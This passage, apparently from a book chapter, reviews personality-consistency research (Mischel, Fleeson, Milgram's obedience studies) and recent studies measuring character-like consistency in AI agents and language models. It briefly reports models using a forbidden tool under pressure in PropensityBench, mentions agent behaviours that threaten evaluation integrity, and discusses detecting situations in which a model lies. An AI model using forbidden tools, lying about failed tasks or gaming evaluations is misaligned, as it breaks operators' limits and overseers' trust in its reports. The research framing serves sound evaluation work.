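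Philosophers writing about character have often had such critical acts in mind. John Doris points out in *Character and Consistency* that Aristotle's brave person stands firm in the most terrifying crises. In this tradition a virtue should be robust, meaning that a person acts on it even when circumstances discourage it. Doris therefore gives most weight to what he calls diagnostic situations, which are unfavorable enough that good behavior is hard to explain except by something about the person. Good behavior is weak evidence of character in a situation where nearly everyone would behave well.

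Doris's point also affects the formulas, which assume that every pair of acts correlates equally, even when one is an everyday act and the other is the critical one. Suppose instead that everyday acts correlate with one another at .20, but with conduct in a crisis at only .05. A record of everyday acts, however long, could then correlate with conduct in a crisis at no more than .05/√.20, or about .11. Testing a model in additional ordinary conversations gives a more precise estimate of its ordinary conduct, but hardly improves the prediction of what it will do with access to someone's accounts. A developer would learn more from a smaller number of tests that resemble the critical case.

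### The dispute over conscientious students

Mischel and Philip Peake tested Epstein's argument in a study of undergraduates at a midwestern college, published in 1982. They asked students there which behaviors counted as conscientious or friendly and where these behaviors occurred, so that the measures would mean something to the people being observed. They then recorded conscientious behavior repeatedly during a semester, in classrooms, dormitories, the library and other places.

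These repeated observations made it possible to separate temporal stability from cross-situational consistency. Students behaved similarly when the same kind of situation came up again, but their behavior varied a great deal between different kinds of situations, as that of Newcomb's boys had. A student could be more conscientious than most people in one place and clearly less so in another. Accidents on single occasions therefore could not fully explain the low correlations in earlier studies, because being reliably conscientious in class did not mean a student was reliably conscientious in the dormitory.

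Epstein, Funder and the psychologist Daryl Bem criticized the study, and Mischel and Peake answered all three in 1983. Both sides agreed on much of the arithmetic. Averaging a student's behavior over repeated occasions in one place removes chance variation but leaves real differences between places. Averaging over places as well produces an overall score, which by Epstein's formula can be reliable even when the correlation between any two places is low. Fleeson says nobody disputes this result and cites Mischel and Peake's reply as an example.

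They disagreed about whether differences in a person's behavior across situations are noise to remove or part of what a psychologist should explain. Mischel grants that overall scores are useful for many purposes. But two students can have the same average when one never misses a class and keeps a chaotic room, and the other often misses class and keeps a tidy room. The average discards the information needed to predict which of them will attend on Monday. Mischel later studied such differences as if–then profiles, which are stable patterns in how a person's behavior changes with the kind of situation.

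In the study, students who considered themselves consistent were more stable over time than other students within the same kind of situation, but their behavior varied just as much between kinds of situation. They had apparently concluded from this stability that they were consistent in general, which may explain why people seem so consistent to themselves. A programmer who has used the same model for the same kind of work every day for a year could draw a similar conclusion about the model. But its steady conduct in that work may be of little use in predicting how it would negotiate a contract.

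Some people may be more consistent than others, as Bem and Andrea Allen proposed in 1974. Direct attempts to replicate their study failed, but Xi (2023), in *Consistent Across Situations*, found such differences by measuring the same people many times. People whose outgoing behavior was steady in one situation tended to be steady in others. The same was true of neuroticism, but not of agreeableness or conscientiousness, the traits closest to what people mean by a kind or careful assistant. Someone who is consistently kind at work may therefore be less consistent at home.

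### Wide variation around a stable average

In a 2001 study, Fleeson measured both the average and the variation in people's behavior. Participants carried handheld computers for a few weeks and, several times a day, rated from 1 to 7 how they were behaving at that moment on each of five broad traits. This produced a distribution of behavior for each person on each trait.

A typical person's behavior varied more from one occasion to another than people differed from one another on average. It varied as much as emotions did, although people usually think of emotions as temporary and personality as lasting. Someone who knew only that a woman was extraverted could not have said with much confidence how she was acting at three o'clock on a given afternoon.

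But when Fleeson averaged each person's ratings for one week and compared them with another week's average, the correlations were typically around .9. Epstein's formula predicts this. If people gave five ratings a day, or 35 a week, a correlation of .20 between single moments would produce a correlation of .90 between weeks. Fleeson concludes that both sides of the person–situation debate were right, because traits predict a person's average behavior over weeks well but their behavior at a particular moment poorly.

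The .9 doesn't show that behavior carries over to new kinds of situation. Most people have the same job, family and friends from week to week, so their average could stay the same even if a change of job would alter it. The participants also rated their own behavior, and someone who thinks of herself as outgoing may give herself high ratings every week.

A recent study of online posts also found more variation within people than between them, but it is weak evidence. In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) took three posts by each of 1,667 Reddit users, all from different forums, and used GPT-4o to infer each user's personality, values, motives and attitude to risk. About 74 percent of the variance was within users rather than between them, but that figure includes measurement error, which may have been large. Two methods of estimating the same trait from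 the same posts gave results that correlated at only .06 on average.

### Epstein's test on AI agents

In September 2026, Zhao and colleagues applied Epstein's approach to language models. Their method has a great advantage over his because agents leave a complete record of what they do. The researchers collected 345,667 records from 21 public collections of agent runs, on tasks from software engineering to customer dialogue. The runs also differed in their harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. After removing unsuitable records, they kept at most 30 runs for each combination of model, task and harness, which left 27,803 runs by 80 models.

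They measured 318 features of each run. Of these, 211 described the agent's actions, such as how often it planned or went back to planning after evaluating a result. They counted these actions by having another language model label what the agent was doing in each of 947,383 steps. The other 107 features came from a program that counts kinds of words, such as "we", polite expressions and negations.

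After removing the effects of task and harness, the researchers found that 179 features were stable within a task. Of those, 118 were also consistent across tasks. The other third or so were like Anna's talkativeness, stable in one setting but a poor predictor of behavior in another. Of the 118, 79 also distinguished between models, meaning that differences between models accounted for at least 10 percent of the remaining variance between runs.

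Features about language passed these tests much more often than features about actions. The final 79 features include 48 of the 107 about language (45 percent) but only 31 of the 211 about actions (15 percent). The W. W. Norton chapter describes a similar pattern in people, whose expressive behavior, such as gesturing or talking loudly, tends to be consistent across situations, while their goal-directed behavior depends more on the situation. If this is also true of agents, a model's manner of speaking could give users the impression of a constant character even when the way it works changes from task to task.

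Zhao and colleagues based their .30 cut-off for consistency on Mischel's ceiling, but the cut-off is easier for models to meet than for people. The ceiling came largely from single measures of behavior, while Zhao and colleagues correlated averages over at least five runs and often many more, and averaging raises correlations. Still, most of the surviving features were well above .30. The median consistency of the 31 action features was .51, and the use of "we" reached .71. Models therefore seem to have working habits that carry over across kinds of tasks.

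These habits predict a model's average much better than they predict its behavior on a single run. For the median action feature, differences between models accounted for .16 of the variance. This share is the r in Epstein's formulas, so even a perfectly known average would correlate with the model's score on one further run at only √.16, or .40, which is about the same limit as for people.

The action labels are another weakness. One person checked 56 steps, and their agreement with the labeling model was only .30 overall and .22 for planning, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. High stability doesn't remove this doubt, because a labeling model that mislabels one agent's phrasing as planning will probably do so every time.

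### Six habits, and the decline of polite wording

Factor analysis, a statistical method for grouping features that rise and fall together, reduced the 79 features to six factors. The table shows how each factor correlates with a model's release date and its success at the tasks.

| Factor | What a high-scoring agent does | Release date | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planful | States what it will do next at almost every step | .42 | .38 |
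| Deliberate | Analyzes what it has observed before acting | −.24 | .06 |
| Talkative | Writes in full sentences | −.36 | .00 |
| Responsible | Uses words such as "we", "you", "please" and "thanks" | −.68 | −.31 |
| Energetic | Narrates its own checking in a cheerful tone | −.53 | −.20 |
| Absolutist | Uses words such as "not", "never" and "always" | −.06 | −.11 |

Five of the six factors changed little when the researchers repeated the analysis leaving out one kind of task at a time. The absolutist factor was less stable and changed considerably when they left out software engineering.

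The largest trend is the fall in polite, collaborative wording. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o used far more of it than the other models, while newer models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 were among the lowest. Zhao and colleagues suggest that training for agent work rewards brief, plan-driven execution over conversational style. They did not test this explanation, and the correlation with release date could also reflect other changes in how developers train models.

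The name "responsible" is misleading because the factor measures only wording. Older models were more polite and probably also less capable, which could explain the factor's negative correlation with task success even if politeness doesn't make agents fail.

The six factors had almost no relation to models' self-reports on a Big Five questionnaire. Four of the factors have a natural counterpart among the Big Five traits, and the strongest correlation in the expected direction was .12, between planning and self-reported conscientiousness. Agents that used more collaborative wording had slightly lower self-reported agreeableness (−.20), though this could easily be chance. The average correlation, ignoring sign, was .11, which chance alone could explain. The significance levels that Zhao and colleagues report suggest that about 65 models had questionnaire scores, and with that many models, unrelated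 measures would produce an average of about .10.

None of the 79 features records whether an agent lied, broke a rule or caused harm. One of the 21 sources was a collection of agent behaviors that threaten the integrity of evaluations, but the analysis counted planning and pronouns in those runs, as it did in all the others. Its results are therefore evidence of consistent working style, which matters to someone choosing a coding assistant. They are not evidence of consistent honesty, since an agent that plans carefully in every kind of task could also plan a fraud carefully.

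## Traits that depend on the situation

Zhao and colleagues found that about a third of the habits that were stable within one kind of agent task did not carry over to other kinds. Mischel's if–then profiles are one way to understand such habits. A person whose behavior changes with the situation may still be quite predictable to someone who knows the pattern.

### Six weeks at a summer camp

Yuichi Shoda, Mischel and Jack Wright looked for such profiles at a residential summer camp and published their main results in 1994. The camp treated children with behavior problems, particularly aggression. Observers unobtrusively followed each child for an average of 167 hours over six weeks.

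Earlier researchers had usually defined a situation as a place or an activity, such as the dining hall or woodworking. But other children may tease a boy in either, and the teasing may matter more to him than where he is or what he is doing. *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality* (Mischel and Shoda, 1995) describes how the team looked for the features that mattered to the campers. They asked children and staff to say everything they could about particular campers, and noted the conditions people added, such as "when someone teases him about his glasses". The two features that stood out were whether the encounter was pleasant or unpleasant and whether the other person was a child or an adult.

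The researchers chose five situations. Three were unpleasant: a peer teasing, provoking or threatening the child, an adult warning the child, and an adult imposing a time out. Two were pleasant: a peer making a friendly approach and an adult giving praise. They scored each child's behavior in standard deviations above or below the average for that situation. This removes effects common to most children, such as being more aggressive when teased, and leaves only how a child differs from the others. Then they made two profiles for each child from separate sets of encounters and correlated them. If the variation in a child's scores across situations were only noise, these correlations would average zero.

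| Behavior | Average profile stability, all five situations | Three unpleasant situations only |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal aggression | .47 | .48 |
| Compliance | .41 | .45 |
| Whining | .28 | .08 |
| Prosocial talk | .19 | .20 |
| Physical aggression | – | .32 |

The first entry for physical aggression is missing because only one child all summer was physically aggressive after an adult's praise. Chance could explain the .08 and .20 in the last column, but not the other figures. The children's rank in aggression still changed a good deal from one kind of situation to another, as it had in earlier studies. The camp study added evidence that part of this change repeated.

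Child 9 was more than two standard deviations above average in verbal aggression when warned by an adult, but below average when a peer approached in a friendly way. Child 28 was most aggressive toward friendly peers and not especially aggressive after a warning. Overall, the two children were about equally aggressive, according to Macmillan's *Situation-specific profiles of verbal aggression for two children*. Child 9's two profiles correlated at .89 and Child 28's at .49.

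A correlation across only five situations is very imprecise. Even for a child with no stable profile, it would typically fall about .5 above or below zero, so Child 28's .49 means little by itself. The evidence is the average over many children, and even the highest average, .47, accounts for only about 22 percent of the variance. These children also had behavior problems, and their reactions to teasing and warnings may have been unusually strong.

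Differences between people account for only 18 to 33 percent of the variance in how extraverted, agreeable and so on adults are from moment to moment, according to *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations*. The rest leaves room for personal patterns across situations, but it also includes chance and the effects that situations have on everybody.

### Two boys with the same average

A small example shows what an average can hide. Suppose that during the first half of the summer, two boys respond aggressively in these percentages of encounters:

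| | Teased by peers | Corrected by adults | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam | 60 | 10 | 35 |
| Leo | 30 | 40 | 35 |
| Typical child | 40 | 20 | 30 |

A counselor who knows only the averages will expect both boys to be 5 points more aggressive than a typical child in every situation, which means 45 percent when teased and 25 percent when corrected. In the second half of the summer, Sam's figures are 55 percent when teased and 15 percent when corrected, and Leo's are 35 percent for both. All four of the counselor's forecasts are off by 10 points, while forecasts that repeat each boy's earlier figures are off by 5.

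An adult who sees the boys only when correcting them would call Leo the aggressive one, while the other children would name Sam. Both would have good evidence, but it would not let them predict how the boys behave in the other situation.

### The theory built on the camp

Mischel and Shoda explained profiles by what a situation sets off in a person. They listed five kinds of mental units: ways of interpreting events, expectations, feelings, goals, and skills or plans. People differ in which units come to mind easily and in how the units connect. Sam may interpret teasing as an insult, expect the others to laugh at him, feel humiliated, want to save face, and have insults ready. An adult's correction sets off none of these reactions. The connections stay the same all summer, but the reactions they produce change with each encounter.

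The same system is supposed to explain both a person's average level of a behavior and the pattern of variation around it. Mischel and Shoda compare personality with the weather. Knowing that San Francisco is generally cooler than Los Angeles is useful, but a meteorologist who studied only such averages would learn little about why the weather changes. Mischel adds that computer simulations of a system like this produce stable averages and stable profiles.

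The simulations show that such a system could produce the camp results, but not that children have one. A network with enough parts can reproduce almost any profile after the fact, much as Campbell's formula can fit any two percentages. To test the theory, researchers would have to work out what an encounter means to someone, then predict how that person will behave in a new place where the same kind of encounter occurs.

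Mischel and Shoda also drew up profiles for the 63 students in the conscientiousness study. The profiles of students who saw themselves as consistent had an average stability of nearly .5, while those of students who saw themselves as inconsistent were hardly stable at all. People may call themselves consistent because they recognize their own pattern of behavior.

### Narrow virtues

Philosophers drew a more radical conclusion from the same history. In 1999 Gilbert Harman argued that people who explain conduct by character commit the fundamental attribution error, and that character traits as people ordinarily understand them may not exist. Doris argued more moderately that few people have broad virtues such as honesty or compassion, but that many have narrow ones, such as honesty in exams, which are stable in very similar circumstances.

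Hartshorne and May's schoolchildren fit this description well. Ross and Nisbett report that copying from an answer key in March correlated at .79 with copying from one on a similar test in October, whereas different kinds of honesty test correlated at only about .23. A narrow virtue resembles a single point on an if–then profile. Mischel and Shoda expected one underlying system to connect the points, while Doris thought that a person's character may be fragmented.

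Besides such correlations, Harman and Doris relied on experiments, including Milgram's, in which small changes in circumstance had large effects. John Darley and Daniel Batson published one of the best known in 1973. They had 40 students at Princeton Theological Seminary prepare a short talk and walk to another building to record it. Some were to speak about jobs for seminarians and others about the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveler stops to help an injured stranger. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, who coughed and groaned.

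The researchers had told some students that they were late, some that the assistant was ready for them, and some that they had a few minutes to spare. Of those with time to spare, 63 percent offered help, compared with 45 percent of the middle group and 10 percent of those who were late. Funder and Ozer calculated a correlation of −.39 between hurry and helping. The topic of the talk made no statistically significant difference, although 53 percent of those speaking on the parable helped, compared with 29 percent of the others. A real effect of that size could easily go undetected in a sample of 40. Only eight men had time to spare and ten were late, so the famous contrast between those groups is based on five men who helped in the first and one in the second.

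Alice Isen and Paula Levin reported a more striking result in 1972. They left a dime in the coin return of some public telephones in shopping malls, and as each caller left, a woman dropped a folder of papers nearby. Fourteen of the 16 people who had found a dime helped her pick up the papers, compared with one of the 25 who had not. This is a correlation of about .85, four times the typical effect in social psychology.

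In 1978, Batson and colleagues tested how hurry affects helping. They told some students that the researcher badly needed their results. In this group, 10 percent of the hurried students helped, compared with 50 percent of the others. Among students who believed that their results hardly mattered, 70 percent of the hurried students helped, compared with 80 percent of the others. Hurry seems to reduce helping, but mainly when stopping would let somebody else down. The students who walked past may have been torn between two obligations rather than indifferent.

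The evidence that finding a dime makes people more helpful has held up less well. Levin and Isen found in 1975 that people who had just found a dime were more likely to mail a letter left behind by someone else. But a 1974 test by Blevins and Murphy, which used dropped papers, found no relation between finding a dime and helping, and Weyant and Clark failed to replicate the letter result in 1977. The original figures are too unreliable to support a theory of character.

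### Was virtue ever supposed to be common?

Defenders of virtue reply that these experiments challenge the claim that virtue is common, which nobody made. Aristotle thought that virtue takes long training, which few people complete. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) cites a version of this reply by the philosopher Micah Lott, who treats virtue as a skill that people have to cultivate. If virtue is rare, it isn't surprising that only one hurried man in ten stopped to help.

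This reply preserves virtue as an ideal but weakens the case for ordinary judgments of character. If hardly anyone is honest in the full sense, then a person who calls a colleague honest, and relies on that judgment in a situation new to both of them, is probably making a mistake. Doris could accept the ideal and still keep most of his conclusion.

A second reply is that the experiments did not measure how people behave in general. Darley and Batson saw each student only once, so they could not tell whether the men who walked past were usually less helpful than the others. As with LaPiere's hotels, the results show that the group's behavior shifted, but not whether its members still ranked the same relative to one another. Testing that would require observing the same people both hurried and unhurried, with many kinds of need. Doris answered that a truly compassionate person should not be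 put off by something trivial, even once. His answer would have force if finding a dime had really affected whether people helped, but it has less force when the influence is a promise to be somewhere on time.

Hartshorne and May tested the same children repeatedly, so their work is stronger evidence for narrow virtues than the seminarian or dime studies.

### Moral answers after an irrelevant story

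In February 2026, Shaw and colleagues ran a test similar to the dime experiment on language models. They placed an unrelated short story or image before a moral question. There were 30 stories and 30 images, with equal numbers of positive, neutral and negative ones. A positive story might describe a pleasant picnic, a neutral one getting ready for work, and a negative one a foul smell. They left out extreme events, such as a death in the family, that might reasonably excuse someone from a duty. They tested stories on GPT-4.1 and three small models, and measured how the probability of each answer changed.

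One set of questions had 687 clear-cut choices, such as whether to help or ignore the victim of a hit-and-run. Negative stories lowered the probability that Llama 3.2 3B would choose the moral option by about 30 percentage points on average. In these choices, negative stories never lowered a model's score by more than 9 points relative to neutral ones, so at least 20 of Llama's 30 points came from putting any story before the question, even a neutral one about getting ready for work.

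Emotional tone mattered much more when models judged other people. Across 500 everyday situations, negative stories raised the probability that Gemma 3 4B would answer "It's wrong" by 48 points compared with no story and 53 points compared with a neutral one. On 250 longer Reddit accounts of personal conflicts, probabilities shifted by up to 28 points, but the direction varied by model.

Telling the models to ignore irrelevant circumstances didn't reliably reduce the effect, and it made the effect larger in Gemma and Llama. One chain of reasoning from Qwen3 4B included the possibility that an untidy roommate had put the user in a bad mood. Shaw and colleagues suggest that models answer partly by predicting what a person would do, and that people in their training text seldom behave well in bad conditions. If that is right, the model's answer is closer to a prediction of what an irritable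 person would do than to a choice of its own.

The effects were consistently smaller in GPT-4.1, and larger models were somewhat less sensitive, though with exceptions, so the results may be a poor guide to current systems. The models also only picked an answer and didn't have to act on it. A shift that moves most models the same way reflects the situation, like the rise in aggression when children are teased. To show a profile, a model would have to react to unpleasant stories in its own way, and do so again with unpleasant stories it had not seen before.

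### Personality scores in twelve settings

In *PTCBENCH*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (February 2026) measured personality scores directly by giving a Big Five questionnaire to four models and to two agent frameworks that both ran on GPT-4o-mini. The systems answered it first with no setting and then under 12 conditions. Six were places, such as a bar, a campus or a workplace, and six were life events, such as marriage, divorce or losing a job. The study produced 39,240 records.

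Some scores changed substantially on a scale with a maximum of 60. When the prompt described a divorce, GPT-4o-mini's extraversion fell by 10.3 points and its neuroticism rose by 11.6. Claude Sonnet 4's conscientiousness fell by more than 12 points in response to negative events. Gemini 2.0 Flash's extraversion rose by up to 9.3 points when the prompt described starting a relationship or getting married.

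The instructions explain much of this. Yu and colleagues told each model to immerse itself fully in the situation, said that the place and event might influence its thoughts, and showed it some of its earlier answers and scores before asking it to take the test again. A model that follows instructions will change its answers in the expected direction. Yu and colleagues conclude that models react to life events much more strongly than people do, but they are comparing models that read a sentence about a divorce with people in the cited studies who had gone through one.

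The software around a model also mattered. GPT-4o-mini by itself typically lost about 2 points of conscientiousness in the places where its score fell. The same model lost nearly 20 points in several places when it ran in the AutoGen framework, so a profile measured in one framework may not hold in another.

The repeated runs offer only limited evidence of stability. Averaged scores from repeated runs under the 12 conditions had a reliability of .85 to .98, but the researchers partly guaranteed this by automatically repeating any set of runs that fell below .80. The repeated runs also used the same description of each setting, so they can't show whether a model would react the same way if a divorce were described in different words.

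PTCBench's published results also conflict in places. The text describes increases of up to 10 points in Gemini's openness and extraversion in some settings, such as a vehicle, while the detailed table gives small negative coefficients for both. PTCBench is good evidence that a described setting can change how a model fills in a questionnaire, but weaker evidence of the exact size of the change.

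### Changing a trait from the inside

Zhang, Wang and Su (July 2026) asked in *From Representations to Behaviors* whether one feature inside a model could influence a trait in many situations. They studied an 8-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had built on Llama, using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, few of which are active at once.

For each Big Five trait, they wrote 500 pairs of reactions, each with a high-trait and a low-trait reaction to the same situation. They looked for features that were active much more often for one kind of reaction than the other, and chose one per trait after checking that changing it altered the model's replies. Then they strengthened or weakened that feature while the model gave advice in a separate set of realistic situations. The table shows the share of its valid answers that picked a high-trait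 option.

| Trait | Feature steered down | No change | Feature steered up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | .63 | .71 | .78 |
| Conscientiousness | .83 | .87 | .90 |
| Extraversion | .40 | .45 | .66 |
| Neuroticism | .10 | .21 | .44 |
| Openness | .52 | .52 | .54 |

All five traits moved in the expected direction, though openness barely changed. At least 94 percent of the answers remained coherent and usable. Another method of changing the model's internal activity raised neuroticism to .93 but left only 14 percent of answers valid. The features also affected scores on tests of social skill. Strengthening the extraversion feature improved expressive skill and perspective taking but worsened attention to detail.

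This is the best evidence of the three for something like a broad trait in a model, because changing a single feature shifted choices across a collection of situations. But each score is an average over those situations, so an increase from .45 to .66 could come from a modest change in all of them or a very large change in a few kinds, which would be different profiles. Because the study tested only one model, it also can't show whether models differ from one another in a lasting way.

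Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Personas*, come closer to claiming an if–then profile. They gave Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B opposite persona prompts, such as extraverted and introverted, and looked for neurons (small units inside a model) that were active more often under one prompt than the other. The set of neurons they found varied across 30 conversation topics. Within a topic, different questions produced similar activity, which Wei and colleagues interpret as a consistent link between situation and behavior.

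The researchers measured a link between a question's topic and internal activity, and questions about the same topic share much of their vocabulary. They also displayed the clusters using a statistical method that searches for the directions that best separate groups the researcher has already labeled. Clear clusters are therefore weak evidence of a personality, since a model without one would still process questions about cooking differently from questions about law.

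### Telling a profile from a reaction to wording

None of these studies drew up an individual's pattern twice from separate encounters and compared the two, as Shoda, Mischel and Wright did. For a language model, the encounters also have to differ in wording, because wording alone can change its behavior. In PropensityBench, pressure made Gemini 2.0 Flash far more likely to use a forbidden tool, which looks like an if–then pattern, but o4-mini became far more likely to use the tool when it was simply given a harmless name.

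A suitable test would take one behavior, such as truthfully reporting a failed task, and several kinds of situation, such as a tight deadline, an angry manager or a lack of oversight. Different people would write many versions of each situation without seeing one another's wording. Researchers would then run many models on all the versions and subtract each model's overall average and each situation's average, as the camp study in effect did. The remainder has three parts: the model's stable reaction to that kind of situation, with variance P; its reaction to the particular wording, with variance W; and chance, with variance N.

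The researchers would divide the versions into two halves, with k versions of each situation in each half, and correlate each model's two profiles. The expected correlation is roughly

P / (P + (W + N)/k)

If they instead ran the same versions twice, it would be

(P + W/k) / (P + (W + N)/k)

The second formula counts reactions to wording as if they belonged to the profile. Suppose that W is .3, N is .1 and each half has 10 versions of every situation:

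| | Same wording both times | New wording the second time |
|---|---|---|
| Models with real profiles (P = .1) | .93 | .71 |
| Models without profiles (P = 0) | .75 | 0 |

An auditor who reused the prompts would find high correlations in both rows and might conclude that both groups of models have a character. New wording separates the groups completely, but the test needs many versions of each situation. With one version of each situation in each half, the correlation for the models with real profiles would be only .20, and few auditors would notice the profiles.

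The test should include neutral stories like those of Shaw and colleagues, so that a reaction to extra text isn't mistaken for a reaction to pressure. It should also include a second agent framework, given AutoGen's effect on GPT-4o-mini. The habits that Zhao and colleagues found to be stable in one kind of task but not in others would be a natural place to start. The evidence so far doesn't show whether they are if–then profiles or reactions to the standard instructions that runs on the same task often share.

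If a model has a real profile, its developer could find the kinds of situation in which it lies and keep it out of them, as a camp counselor might keep Sam away from the boys who tease him. If the model reacts mostly to wording, no such list of situations exists, and a good result on one version of a test gives little assurance about the next.

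## Obedience, companions and the pressure of a situation

A situation can bring out differences between individuals, but it can also push most people in the same direction, sometimes much further than their ordinary behavior would suggest. The best-known evidence comes from the obedience experiments Milgram ran at Yale in 1961 and 1962.

### Milgram's experiment

In *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, Milgram (1963) recruited 40 men aged 20 to 50 from the New Haven area, including postal clerks, teachers, engineers and laborers. Each man met what seemed to be another volunteer, a mild-mannered accountant who was secretly working with Milgram. They drew slips to decide who would be the teacher and who the learner in a study of punishment and memory. Both slips said "Teacher", so the accountant always became the learner. The experimenter then strapped him into a chair in the next room and attached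 an electrode to his wrist.

The teacher sat at a machine with 30 switches, from 15 to 450 volts. Labels ranged from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock", and the last two switches were marked only "XXX". The machine was fake, but each teacher first received a real 45-volt shock as a sample. The teacher then tested the learner's memory for word pairs and pressed a switch for every wrong answer, moving up one switch each time. At 300 volts, the learner pounded on the wall and stopped answering. He pounded again at 315 volts, and the teacher heard nothing from him after that.

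If a teacher hesitated, the experimenter gave up to four set replies in order, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on." The session ended if the teacher still refused after the fourth. The experimenter could not punish him, and had told him that he would keep the $4.50 for taking part whatever happened.

Twenty-six of the 40 men went to 450 volts. Nobody stopped before 300 volts, where five refused to go further, and another nine stopped between 315 and 375 volts. Many of those who continued sweated, trembled or stuttered, and Milgram reports that participants often strongly disapproved of what they were doing. They disapproved of the act while performing it, whereas LaPiere's hotel owners wrote their refusals months after their staff had welcomed the couple.

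Almost nobody had predicted how many people would obey to the end. Milgram described the procedure to 14 Yale seniors studying psychology, who expected an average of 1.2 percent of people to reach the last switch; the highest guess was 3 percent. Psychiatrists made similar predictions about a version in which the learner shouts and demands to be let out. Milgram recalls in *The Perils of Obedience* that they expected most people to stop by 150 volts and about one in a thousand to reach the last switch. In that version, 25 of the 40 participants reached it.

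The students and psychiatrists seem to have based their predictions on how decent people ordinarily behave. Milgram suggests that a written description may not have conveyed what the situation was like, but people who watched through a one-way mirror also underestimated how many would obey. A user who expects a courteous model to refuse a harmful order makes the same kind of prediction, usually with less knowledge of the situation.

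### What raised and lowered obedience

Milgram ran 23 versions of the experiment. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) compiles the results from his original data sheets. The version with the shouting learner is the standard for comparison.

| Version | Went to 450 volts | Percent |
|---|---|---|
| Participant reads the questions while someone else gives the shocks | 37 of 40 | 92.5 |
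| Standard: learner shouts from the next room | 25 of 40 | 62.5 |
| Learner is in the same room | 16 of 40 | 40 |
| Participant holds the learner's hand on the shock plate | 12 of 40 | 30 |
| Experimenter leaves the room | 9 of 40 | 22.5 |
| Learner is a friend or relative | 3 of 20 | 15 |
| Two fellow teachers refuse to go on | 4 of 40 | 10 |
| Participant chooses the level of each shock | 1 of 40 | 2.5 |

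In the last row, only one in 40 participants gave the maximum shock when free to choose, so it is unlikely that most wanted to hurt the learner. Across the 21 versions in which obeying meant continuing to the maximum shock, 44 percent of participants did so. The famous figure of 65 percent is well above that average.

Smaller differences between versions are less reliable. Milgram ran one version twice with different pairs of actors, and 26 of 40 people obeyed the first pair while 20 of 40 obeyed the second. Haslam and colleagues analyzed all the versions together and found no reliable effect of location, although textbooks often report that obedience fell when Milgram moved the experiment from Yale to a shabby office in Bridgeport, where 19 of 40 went to the end. Obedience depended more on whether the experimenter gave clear and consistent orders, how close the participant was to the learner,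 and whether other teachers refused.

### Later versions

Researchers can no longer put volunteers through the full procedure because of the distress it causes. The psychologist Jerry Burger noticed that 79 percent of Milgram's participants who continued past 150 volts, where the learner first protests aloud, went on to the end. In *Replicating Milgram* (2009), he therefore tested 70 adults only up to that point. According to the British Psychological Society, 70 percent were willing to go further, compared with 82.5 percent of Milgram's participants.

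If 79 percent of the people willing to continue past 150 volts in Burger's study would also have reached 450 volts, about 55 percent of all participants would have done so, compared with 65 percent in the version he copied. But Burger couldn't check whether people who continue past 150 volts today are as unlikely to stop later as people were in the 1960s.

A French team replaced the scientist with a television host (Bègue, Beauvois and colleagues, 2015, *Personality Predicts Obedience in a Milgram Paradigm*). They brought 76 adults from the Paris area to a studio for what the participants thought was the pilot of a game show. Each participant read out questions to an accomplice in a closed chamber and had to give a shock for each wrong answer, rising in steps of 20 volts to 460. Recorded grunts began at 80 volts, followed by screams and pleas to stop, then silence after 420 volts.

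The host was a weather forecaster from a national channel. Four of her five replies to hesitation resembled Milgram's, and in the fifth she asked what the audience would think. The pilot offered no prize money, but 81 percent of the 32 people in the standard version still went to the end. When the host walked off at 80 volts and left the players alone, only two of seven (28 percent) went to the end. That group was small, but the fall is similar to the one Milgram found when his experimenter left.

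The later studies did not reproduce Milgram's finding that companions who refuse reduce obedience. In Burger's study, seeing another participant refuse did not significantly reduce obedience. In the game show, a production assistant ran onstage and called the game immoral, but 74 percent of participants still went to the end. Milgram's participants had seen two fellow teachers refuse, one after the other. One dissenter may be too few, or an assistant whom the host brushes aside may not count as a companion, but we can't tell from these studies which difference mattered.

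### Did participants believe in the shocks?

If participants guessed that the shocks were fake, their decision to continue revealed nothing about them. Milgram thought that nearly all of them believed the shocks were real. When he asked how painful the last shocks had been, the average answer was 13.4 out of 14.

Gina Perry and colleagues later reanalyzed unpublished records and concluded that people varied in how far they believed the situation was real, and acted accordingly. PsyPost's *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments casts doubts on his claims* (2019) also describes an earlier study of 91 conversations recorded just after the experiment, in which most of the obedient participants defended themselves by saying they had not believed the learner was really being harmed.

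That explanation is ambiguous. The experimenter had assured participants that the shocks were painful but caused no permanent damage, so a man who denied doing harm may have trusted the experimenter rather than seen through him. He also had an obvious reason to excuse himself. Critics of the idea that participants saw through the deception add that participants trembled while using the machine, which they would have had little reason to do if they knew it was fake.

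Doubt that the shocks were real probably raised the obedience rate, but it would have to have been widespread to account for it. If 10 of Milgram's first 40 men were sure that the shocks were fake, and all 10 went to the end, then 16 of the other 30, or 53 percent, still went to the end, far more than the psychiatrists or students expected.

Milgram's procedure was also less uniform than he reported. According to Haslam and colleagues, tape recordings show that the experimenter often went beyond the four set replies. Some participants counted as obedient may have faced more persuasion than the published method implies.

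### Obeying or sharing a cause

The psychologists Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam (not the Haslam of *Meta-Milgram*) accept that people continued to the end of the experiment but dispute that they were simply obeying orders. Jarrett (2017) explains in *New analysis suggests most Milgram participants realised the “obedience experiments” were not really dangerous* that, under their theory of "engaged followership", people do bad things when they believe that these serve a good cause, which in Milgram's laboratory was science. They think a participant has to choose between the experimenter and the learner, and continues if he identifies more with the experimenter's aim.

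This explains why moving the learner closer reduced obedience, since it is harder to put science ahead of a man whose hand you are holding. Reicher and Haslam tested the theory by asking psychologists and students to estimate how strongly a participant would identify with each side in 15 of the versions, then comparing these estimates with the obedience rates. But the estimates came from outsiders, so they are not reports of what the participants felt.

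The game show is a harder case for the theory, because its players had no scientific cause to believe in. They may have identified with the program or wanted their team to win. But if any aim can count as the cause, the theory will fit every result unless researchers measure how much people share that aim before the shocks begin.

### How strong is a strong situation?

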